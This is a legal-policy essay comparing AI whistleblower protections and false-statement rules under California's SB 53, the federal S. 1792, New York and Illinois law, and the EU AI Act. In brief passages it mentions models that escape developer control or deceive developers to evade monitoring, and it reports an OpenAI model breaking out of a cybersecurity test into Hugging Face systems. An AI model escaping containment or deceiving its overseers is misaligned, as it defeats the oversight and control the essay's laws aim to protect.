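As signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Companies do not always publish how much computation they use, so outsiders may not know whom the law covers.

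SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing or complying with their safety frameworks. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many serious harms. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

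- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

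The developer in the earlier example writes, "We believe our model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own," while its logs show otherwise. If the attacks in the logs could cause $2 billion in damage, the statement is about catastrophic risk. If they could cause only $300 million in damage and injure nobody, it probably is not, and the developer could lie about them without breaking this part of SB 53. A false claim that the model could not help a criminal carry out an attack causing $2 billion in damage might also fall outside the ban, because a human would be directing the model.

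Whether a statement about precautions is illegal depends less on how large the danger is. A large developer that falsely claims to have run every test in its framework breaks the law even if the model turns out to be harmless.

SB 53's ban on false statements isn't limited to a particular audience, so it seems to cover statements to officials, investors, private evaluators and the public. Under the older laws, the legality of a false statement depended largely on who received it. The manager in the first section's example, who sent an evaluator a weaker model and called it the company's strongest, arguably made a false statement about the management of catastrophic risk, since outside testing is one of the precautions that a large developer's framework must describe. Only the attorney general, not the evaluator, can sue for the penalty.

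### What "material" and "good faith" add

The Act does not define "material" or identify whose judgement counts, whereas securities law relies on the judgement of a reasonable investor. An evaluator might care about a difference in test scores that would mean nothing to the public. A sensible test would be whether the truth could have changed a decision the audience had to make, such as whether to run more tests, delay a release or warn someone. Rounding a score would not meet that test, but reporting that a model was below a danger threshold when it was above it would.

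As under Rule 10b-5, a half-truth can violate the ban, but complete silence probably cannot. Large developers must still publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the published one.

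The ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Three versions of the cyberattack example show how this might work:

- An executive has read the logs and knows that the sentence is false. The exception does not apply because she did not write it in good faith.
- A communications officer sincerely believes the sentence but never asked the people who tested the model. He acted in good faith, but probably not reasonably.
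- The testers investigate the successful attacks and conclude, with evidence, that a faulty test caused them. The company relies on their conclusion, which later proves wrong. The exception probably applies.

The trade groups' proposed standard would have protected the communications officer unless his failure to ask was reckless. The signed law therefore gives developers less protection than the industry wanted. It also seems stricter than the rule *Omnicare* set for statements to investors, under which a sincere opinion does not create liability just because it was unreasonable.

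The exception does not settle whose good faith counts when an honest person writes a false statement and a colleague who knows it is false lets it stand. If a court looked only at the writer, companies could protect themselves by keeping their spokespeople ignorant, although the requirement that the statement be reasonable should limit this tactic. The Act also does not specify who must prove good faith. Courts often place that burden on the party relying on an exception, which here would be the developer.

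The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements, so it does not excuse a large developer that omits a required result from its published report or fails to follow its own framework. An engineer who finds that a failed test is missing may therefore have a simpler case if she reports it as a breach of the publication rules than as a false statement. The company could still reply that the law requires only a summary.

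### Two routes to protection

SB 53's whistleblower provisions draw on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani and colleagues. The Assembly committee quoted the report's observation that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of law, although a company may break no law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. The report suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

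The Legislature responded partly by making more conduct illegal. A large developer must now comply with its own framework, so any employee can report a breach of it under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. If a framework requires a safety review before release, skipping the review is now a violation, even if the model poses little risk. This would have helped an employee who wanted to report something like the early test of GPT-4 in India.

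SB 53 also created a danger standard, but only for "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, model theft that causes injury or property damage, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

| | Report of a violation | Report of a catastrophic danger |
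|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Any employee | Covered employees |
| What she must reasonably believe | The developer broke a law, such as SB 53 | The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk |
| Outside recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency | The attorney general or a federal authority |
| Inside recipients | A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A manager, or another covered employee with that authority |

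The new provisions also protect covered employees who report violations of SB 53. The danger standard covers some models that the ban on false statements does not, because the Labor Code provisions refer to any "foundation model", a broadly trained, general-purpose model, rather than only those above the computing threshold. A covered employee at a frontier developer could therefore report that one of its smaller models was dangerous, even though a false statement about that model's risk might not be illegal under SB 53.

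The Institute for Law & AI points out two oddities in the list of recipients. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells that office about a danger that breaks no law. The Act also does not define "federal authority", so it is uncertain whether a member of Congress counts.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Sharing reports with directors addresses a complaint from OpenAI's former directors, who said they could not rely on what executives told them. The channel works only if employees trust it. According to the Institute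 for Law & AI, nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to identify the person who made a report, and limiting the channel to covered employees makes that person easier to identify.

SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with an honest but weak suspicion could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the new provisions if the company fires her.

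### Contracts, burden of proof and remedies

Frontier developers may not make or enforce a contract that prevents covered employees from making these reports or those protected by section 1102.5. A consent requirement like the one alleged in the 2024 complaint to the SEC would violate this rule if it blocked a protected report. But SB 53 does not forbid an agreement that bans public criticism while allowing reports to officials. It also does not mention former employees, the people most affected by OpenAI's exit agreements. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year.

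As in *Murray v. UBS*, a covered employee who sues for retaliation must first show that her report contributed to her punishment. The developer must then prove that it would have punished her even if she had not made the report.

The most useful remedy may be a temporary court order, which the employee can request before her case is decided. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. It must also consider whether the retaliation would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. An engineer might get her job back while the case continues, instead of waiting years for a judgment. If she wins, the court can make the developer pay her legal fees.

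SB 53 does not mention lost equity and offers no reward for reporting. Its $1 million penalty applies to false statements but not to retaliation, for which the Labor Code sets a civil penalty of at most $10,000. A private lawsuit is a greater deterrent because the employee can seek damages under existing law.

### Does the employee have to doubt the developer's good faith?

Suppose the engineer reads the sentence about cyberattacks in a system card. She has the logs that contradict it, but does not know who wrote it or whether they had seen the logs. She can reasonably believe that the sentence is false. It is less clear whether that belief is enough to protect her if she reports it, or whether she must also have reason to believe that the good-faith exception does not apply.

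Her employer would argue that it is not enough, because the law protects a report that the developer "has violated" the Act, and a statement that meets the good-faith exception is not a violation. The drafting history supports this argument. The March draft protected reports of false or misleading statements as such, and the Legislature replaced that wording before adding an exception that narrowed the ban on such statements.

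The engineer could answer that good faith is a defence the developer must prove, since the company knows what its executives had read and she usually doesn't. The Act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. In September, after the exception was in the bill, the Assembly committee still wrote that the bill protected "disclosures concerning falsehoods or misrepresentations" in developers' frameworks and transparency reports, without mentioning good faith. This is only modest evidence of legislators' intent, because the committee had used nearly the same sentence in July, before the exception existed.

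In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the Labor Department's appeals board held that an employee who reports suspected fraud does not have to establish every element of fraud. California courts do not have to follow that decision, but its reasoning fits SB 53 well because both laws protect people who see only part of what happened.

The employer's reading seems closer to the text, but it requires less of the engineer than it first appears to. The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so she needs grounds to doubt only one of them. Without accusing anyone of lying, she can say that a careful company would have checked its own logs before publishing the sentence. Given repeated successes that nobody has explained, she should be protected under either reading.

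The choice matters more when she knows the company's explanation and disagrees with it. Suppose her colleagues reviewed the logs, blamed a faulty test and showed her their evidence. She still thinks they are wrong but accepts that their view is honest and reasonable. On the employer's reading, she does not believe that anyone broke the law, so her report of a false statement is not protected. If she is a covered employee and thinks the danger is specific and substantial, she can report the danger instead, and the company's good faith becomes irrelevant. A colleague outside the safety team does not have that option. A cautious employee would therefore write down why she believes the statement is false and why the company should have known.

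### The case for and against the law's limits

Critics object most to how many people the law leaves out. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* attributes these exclusions to bargaining with industry in the final weeks, and reports that the governor's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. "Illusion" is too strong for a law that lets any employee report a false statement about catastrophic risk, but the criticism is fair for reports of danger. The definition of a covered employee, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, could include everyone who works on information security or only the few people responsible for catastrophic risks, so an engineer may not find out which reading applies until she is in court.

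One argument for limiting protection to people who work on serious incidents is that they are well placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. The trade groups feared that even this group would be large enough for some members to abuse the protection and expose trade secrets. That concern explains why a law might restrict what employees can disclose, or to whom, but it is a weak reason to protect only one of two engineers who send the same test log to the attorney general.

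The loss of protection for outside evaluators is harder to defend. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill no longer protected third-party auditors or third-party red-teamers, who probe models for dangerous behaviour. The July draft had also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms and their staff from taking concerns about catastrophic risks or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer. That clause would have made it safer for evaluators to report a developer, although the developer could still have dropped them for doing so. The trade groups' concern about confusing contractors with employees hardly applied to the clause, which named outside organisations separately. A contractor who works full time for one developer for years might persuade a court that she is an employee, but an evaluator on a short contract probably could not.

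Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the law's definitions of harm an unprecedented and high bar for employees. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law can cover serious harm to a single person. Several hundred deaths might not qualify either if they happened in separate incidents. An engineer who can show that a model completed an attack in a test can still only guess how many people a real attack would injure.

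The trade groups had the opposite complaint, that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, especially in research, where experts disagree about what is risky. They also argued that one industry didn't need its own law because existing laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, already protected people who reported dangers to public safety. They were wrong about Sarbanes-Oxley, which didn't protect the employee who reported polluted groundwater. Their point about subjectivity is better, but the requirement of reasonable belief partly addresses it, since an employee has to show why a sensible person with her information would have been alarmed.

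The law also does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. The Legislature kept employee reports out of public records because it found that they could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident, which helps explain the lack of protection. That is a good reason to keep the details of a bioweapon test confidential, but not to punish someone for saying publicly that her employer skipped a test, since that disclosure would not help an attacker.

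Another objection is that the ban could make developers less open. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that any statement about catastrophic risk now carries legal risk, which gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The good-faith exception partly answers this, because it lets a company share an honest and careful estimate that may prove wrong. The compulsory reports also set a minimum level of disclosure. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that without such rules developers might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

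These replies work better for formal documents than for a company's other statements. A developer can still decline to give an interview, or refuse to confirm in writing that an evaluator has its strongest model. It can also write a vaguer framework. The July draft required developers to describe their precautions "in specific detail", but the signed law requires them only to describe how they "approach" each topic. The trade groups had warned that too much detail could help attackers and tie companies to outdated methods. But a vaguer framework makes it harder for an employee to show that the company has broken it or lied about following it.

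A protected report may also achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A report of deception is more useful here than a report of danger, because a false statement gives the attorney general grounds to sue a large developer. The state's Justice Department estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out an earlier version of the bill, which also required it to receive incident reports.

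The attorney general must publish anonymised and combined information about covered employees' reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027. This information will not include reports that employees make to their managers or to federal authorities.

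## Federal, New York and European rules, 2025 and 2026

SB 53 gives little protection to a developer's contractors or to staff who work outside California. A bill in Congress would protect both groups, but it had not passed by early December 2026. New York's frontier AI law leaves employee protection to an older statute, and Illinois also has a general law that protects some reports of danger. The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act and, under certain conditions, lets them go to the press.

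### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S. 1792, in May 2025. It would forbid employers to punish people for reporting either of two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means".
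- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill's definition of a security vulnerability does not require a breach of law or proof that anyone would be harmed. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's security, which argued that foreign governments could steal the company's secrets, would probably have met it. He might still have had to persuade a court that the directors he sent it to were "working for" the company, as the bill requires of people who receive internal reports. Sharing his other document with three outside researchers would not have been protected.

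The second half of the definition of "AI violation" takes its danger standard from the law for federal employees and adds a condition. The employee must reasonably believe both that the danger exists and that someone has failed to respond to it properly. An engineer who reports that a model can help make a bioweapon may not be describing a violation if her colleagues are already fixing the problem. This condition may matter little in practice, because people seldom risk their jobs to report a danger they think their employer is handling well.

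The danger standard in S. 1792 is much easier to meet than SB 53's, which covers only catastrophic risks. The bill would also protect people whom current law may not. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They consider it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and warned the government. Under S. 1792, she would have had to show a specific danger to public safety or national security. That would be difficult for a break-in that injures nobody, but she could plausibly have done it, whereas SB 53's danger standard would have required her to foresee a catastrophe.

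S. 1792 covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer to include anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, so it would apply to small start-ups and evaluators as well as large developers. An evaluator could not dismiss a tester for telling Congress about a client. But the client would normally not be the tester's employer, so the bill would not stop the client from ending the evaluator's access to its models. People who advise a developer without pay would not be protected.

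The protections cover reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. They do not cover reports to journalists or private evaluators.

### Deadlines, money and contracts

Under the bill, a person who suffers retaliation would file a complaint with the Labor Department and could sue in federal court, with a right to a jury trial, if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill uses the procedure of the airline whistleblower statute of 2000, so the burden of proof would work as in *Murray v. UBS*.

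The bill sets no deadline for complaints to the Labor Department, so the 90-day limit in the airline statute, whose procedure it borrows, probably applies. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but that period applies to lawsuits, which can only follow a complaint to the Department. Whistleblowers who rely on the six years could miss the earlier deadline. The original Sarbanes-Oxley deadline was also 90 days, and it defeated many claims. Congress could fix this by writing a longer deadline into the section on complaints.

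A winning employee would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. The bill doesn't mention equity. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in shares, and is out of work for a year would receive about $1.1 million if "back pay" includes the shares. If it means salary alone, doubling it gives her $557,000, which only replaces what she lost. She could ask for the shares separately, because the bill allows "any other appropriate remedy", but that award would be at the judge's discretion.

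No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a dispute into arbitration. The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". This would probably have stopped OpenAI from cancelling a former employee's vested equity because she had spoken to a senator, but it would not have protected her if she had criticised the company in a newspaper. The bill does not expressly bar a company from suing over a broken confidentiality agreement, though the ban on waivers would give the employee a good defence if she had reported to a protected recipient.

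### Whether a lie to a private evaluator would count

The bill's definitions do not mention deception. Whether an employee could safely report a false statement would again depend largely on who had received that statement.

| Who received the false statement | Would S. 1792 protect a report of it to the government? |
|---|---|
| Federal officials testing the model | Yes, since lying to them can break section 1001 |
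| Investors | Yes, if it appears to be securities fraud, even at a private company |
| A state agency | Only if it also breaks federal law or leaves a specific danger unaddressed |
| Customers or the public | Sometimes, because the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices |
| A private evaluator | Usually only if the lie hides a specific danger |

The bill would fill two gaps in federal law. It would protect employees who report lies told to officials, and engineers at privately held developers who report a fraud on investors only to their managers.

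In the first section's invented case, the manager's swap of models is not a security lapse and probably breaks no federal law. The engineer would have to argue that the finished model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is a substantial and specific danger, and that deceiving the people hired to look for it is a failure to respond appropriately. Her argument is strong if the attacks would hit hospitals or power stations. If the hidden capability were merely embarrassing, she would have no protection, even if the manager lied deliberately.

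Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, proposes extending "AI violation" to cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols, and gives OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o as an example. This change would also cover the lie to the evaluator if the developer's protocol promised outside testers the strongest model. But a company could reduce its exposure by promising less, a drawback Bullock and Arnold identified. A narrower amendment could extend the definition to knowingly false statements made to anyone the developer has engaged to assess a model's risks. That would protect the engineer without making every departure from an internal procedure reportable, and a developer could not avoid it by weakening its protocol.

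The White House accord of 29 September 2026 makes this gap more important. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misled one of these auditors would break a promise to the president, but that by itself would not violate federal law.

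### The bill in Congress

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman later in 2025 to support the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

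In late September 2026 Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual vote but that a single senator can block by objecting. The bill was still pending in November. Legal 500 reports the attempt but does not name an objector. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) shows that Senator Ted Cruz's well-publicised objection on 29 September was to a different measure, Senator Mark Warner's bill to set up an AI Safety Board.

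Cruz said that federal standards for advanced AI "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". If other Republicans insist on that, a short bill protecting whistleblowers from retaliation could stall until Congress settles the much harder dispute over state AI laws.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the defence bill, and that the AI provisions attracting most attention concerned chip exports. If Congress does not pass S. 1792, on its own or as part of another bill, before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have Democratic majorities in both houses. Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats.

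### What pre-emption would do to employees

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Many whistleblower laws, including section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protect reports of legal violations, so if Congress pre-empts a state duty, an employee can no longer report a breach of it.

The most developed proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. DLA Piper's *US Federal* summarises three of its sections on frontier models. Section 111 required developers to disclose information about the models, section 112 required a form of outside audit, and section 113 barred retaliation against whistleblowers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) describes the aim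 as turning the leading state laws on all three subjects into national standards. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, or face civil penalties and injunctions.

In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have left in place state rules on how people use AI, along with general statutes on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

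The proposal was then split up, and its rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

Suppose that the FRONTIER Act, or something like it, replaced SB 53's main duties. A developer in California publishes a safety framework that requires a review before each release, and then skips one. At present any of its employees can report this under section 1102.5, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. What would happen after pre-emption depends on what Congress put in place of the state duty:

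- If federal law also required developers to follow their frameworks, the employee would keep her protection, since section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal statutes as well as state ones. If S. 1792 had passed, she could use that too.
- If federal law required a framework but not compliance with it, skipping the review would be legal again. She could report it only if she thought the model itself was dangerous.
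- If federal law had no equivalent of SB 53's ban on false statements, a developer could announce that it had carried out the review, and an employee would have to find another law that the announcement broke.

The protections against retaliation are less likely to be overridden than the duties. Section 1102.5 applies to every industry and does not regulate how AI is built, so a court would be unlikely to find it overridden. It is less certain that SB 53's own whistleblower provisions would survive, because they apply only to frontier developers, and an employee who relies on them risks being dismissed before the question is settled.

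The proposal was still changing at the end of 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that were less strict, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under that version, employees could lose the protection of a state duty only if the federal duty were at least as demanding. If each law were stricter in different places, the result would depend largely on how a court compared them.

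Anthropic had circulated its own draft federal bill. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticised it because it would have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Most of his criticism concerned who could order a company to stop training a model, but the clause on publication would also have reduced what employees could report. Anthropic responded by promising to rewrite the pre-emption language.

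Critics sometimes underrate the case for a single national standard. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte argues that it would spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states. Uniform duties would also help employees, because an engineer could learn one set of rules and keep the same protection if she moved from San Francisco to Seattle. Employees would lose that advantage if Congress removed the state duties before creating federal ones.

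### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally included clauses protecting employees of large developers, but the legislature removed them before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments replaced much of the text with language from SB 53. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

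The version that passed in June 2025 banned *knowingly* false or materially misleading statements about the documents required of developers. The amended Act follows SB 53's broader ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations is three times California's.

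The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clauses, but this matters less than it would in most states because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees. Since 2022 it has covered anyone who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects former employees and individual contractors, and it applies to companies of any size. An employee who wins can recover her job and lost pay, as well as punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

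An engineer in New York could report a dangerous model whether or not anyone had lied about it. From January 2027 she could also report a false statement about catastrophic risk as a breach of the RAISE Act. If she thought her colleagues had misread the test logs honestly, she could report the danger without disputing their good faith. In California, only covered employees can report a danger in this way, and only if the risk is catastrophic.

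Section 740 does not protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators. It also normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, which is a problem if the employer is responsible for the deception. There are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger and for cases where she reasonably believes that telling her employer would lead someone to destroy evidence. An engineer who has seen a manager's message about swapping models has a decent argument for the evidence exception, but one who has found only an unexplained gap in a system card should probably tell a supervisor first.

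Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, but Illinois should count as another. Its legislature passed a bill on frontier model safety in 2026, shortly before the federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state's general Whistleblower Act, as amended from January 2025, protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the frontier law does not forbid what their employer did.

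The Illinois Act requires only a good-faith belief, so it protects an employee whose suspicion is honest but weak. It covers disclosures to government agencies, supervisors, officers and board members and, unusually, to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the disclosure. Legislators were presumably thinking of subcontractors and staffing agencies, but read literally, the clause could cover an engineer who tells a manager at an external evaluator that her company sent the wrong model. She would have to believe that a law has been broken or that the model is dangerous, and the evaluator would then have to raise the matter with the company. No other American law discussed here comes as close to protecting such a disclosure.

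Both state laws have limited reach because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do most of their work on frontier models in California and London. An employee in San Francisco usually cannot rely on the New York or Illinois statute merely because her employer sells its products in that state. The RAISE Act can punish a Californian developer for a false statement, but an engineer who reports it will probably have to rely on California law to protect her job.

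### Misleading the authorities under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

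The Commission can now fine such a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a formal request. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. For other AI systems, the maximum fine for misleading national authorities is €7.5 million or, for larger companies, 1% of turnover if that is higher.

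The European rule is also stricter about what counts as misleading. It covers negligence, so sincere belief would not protect an executive who never asked the testers what they had found. It also covers incomplete answers, so a developer that left out a failed test when asked for all its results could not argue that an omission is not a statement.

However, the rule applies only to replies to the authorities and does not mention what developers tell private evaluators or the public. A lie to an evaluator could still lead to a breach. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. If the lie leads the evaluator to test the wrong model, the test hardly satisfies that duty. The developer might also commit a breach by passing the evaluator's mistaken finding to the Commission's AI Office,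 which supervises these models.

### Protection for people who report to the AI Office

The Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law, requires every EU country to protect people who report breaches of certain European rules. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported a breach of the Act was protected only if the matter also fell under a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

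In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The proposal did not postpone Article 87 or the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

The Directive uses a violation standard but defines "breach" broadly, to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as well as conduct that is plainly unlawful. People may also report reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal breaches. This helps in cases of deception, because an employee often sees the concealment before she understands what is being concealed. She must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. The Directive does not cover a danger that breaches no European rule, but the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks,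 so failing to deal with a severe danger from a leading model will often be a breach.

The Directive protects contractors, former workers, shareholders, people who work for a company's suppliers, and organisations connected with the person who reports. It counts cancelling a contract as retaliation, so a developer that dropped an evaluator because one of the evaluator's testers had gone to the AI Office could be breaking the law in an EU country. S. 1792 has no equivalent protection for organisations. Once the person shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the Directive presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had other grounds.

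The AI Office opened its own channel for reports in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and exchange messages with the Office through an encrypted inbox. A report to the Office counts as an external report under the Directive, so an employee does not have to report to her employer first.

She can go to the public, and keep her protection, in any of these circumstances:

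- She has reported to the authorities, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority may be colluding with the company.

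These conditions largely satisfy the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, that employees should be free to go public when other processes have failed. They also meet part of Joshua Achiam's objection to it, since with a fixed period an employee knows when she may treat the authorities as having failed her. But an employee who waits three months and then publishes a way to bypass a model's safeguards may still help criminals, although the Directive protects her only for disclosures that she reasonably thinks necessary to reveal the breach.

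The Directive may protect an engineer who goes to a newspaper but not one who confidentially tells a private evaluator. The evaluator is neither her employer nor an authority, and a confidential message to it is not a public disclosure. A company could close this gap by appointing its evaluator to receive internal reports, because the Directive allows an outside organisation to run an employer's internal channel. Staff could then warn the evaluator with full protection.

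The Directive works through national employment laws, so it mostly helps people who work in EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but a German court would be very unlikely to order her reinstatement to a job in California. Google DeepMind's staff in London come under British law instead.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is worded more broadly. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists examples of a healthy risk culture, including telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that she reasonably believes to be true. The information need not concern a breach of law, and the wording is not limited to staff in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed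 the code, xAI has signed only this chapter, and Meta has refused to sign. An employee cannot sue over the code, so its value to her depends on whether the Commission would hold a dismissal against her employer.

### The approaches compared

| Law | Subject of a protected report | Belief required | Recipients | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Violations of law; for covered employees, also catastrophic dangers | Reasonable | Government and certain people inside the company | No |
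| Federal: S. 1792 (not enacted) | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, dangers the company has not addressed | Reasonable | Government, Congress and certain people inside the company | Yes |
| New York: section 740 | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Reasonable | Supervisors and public bodies, usually in that order | Yes, if individuals |
| Illinois: Whistleblower Act | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Good faith | Government, people inside the company, some supervisors at contractual partners | Usually not |
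| EU: AI Act and Directive | Breaches of the AI Act and attempts to conceal them | Reasonable grounds | Employer, authorities and, under conditions, the public | Yes |

California's approach is more predictable. An engineer can compare what her company did with a written duty and know fairly well whether she has something to report, whereas experts may disagree about what counts as a "substantial and specific danger". The best argument for S. 1792 is that AI changes faster than legislators can list what developers must not do. The bill would also protect people in every state, including the contractors whom developers hire to look for dangerous behaviour.

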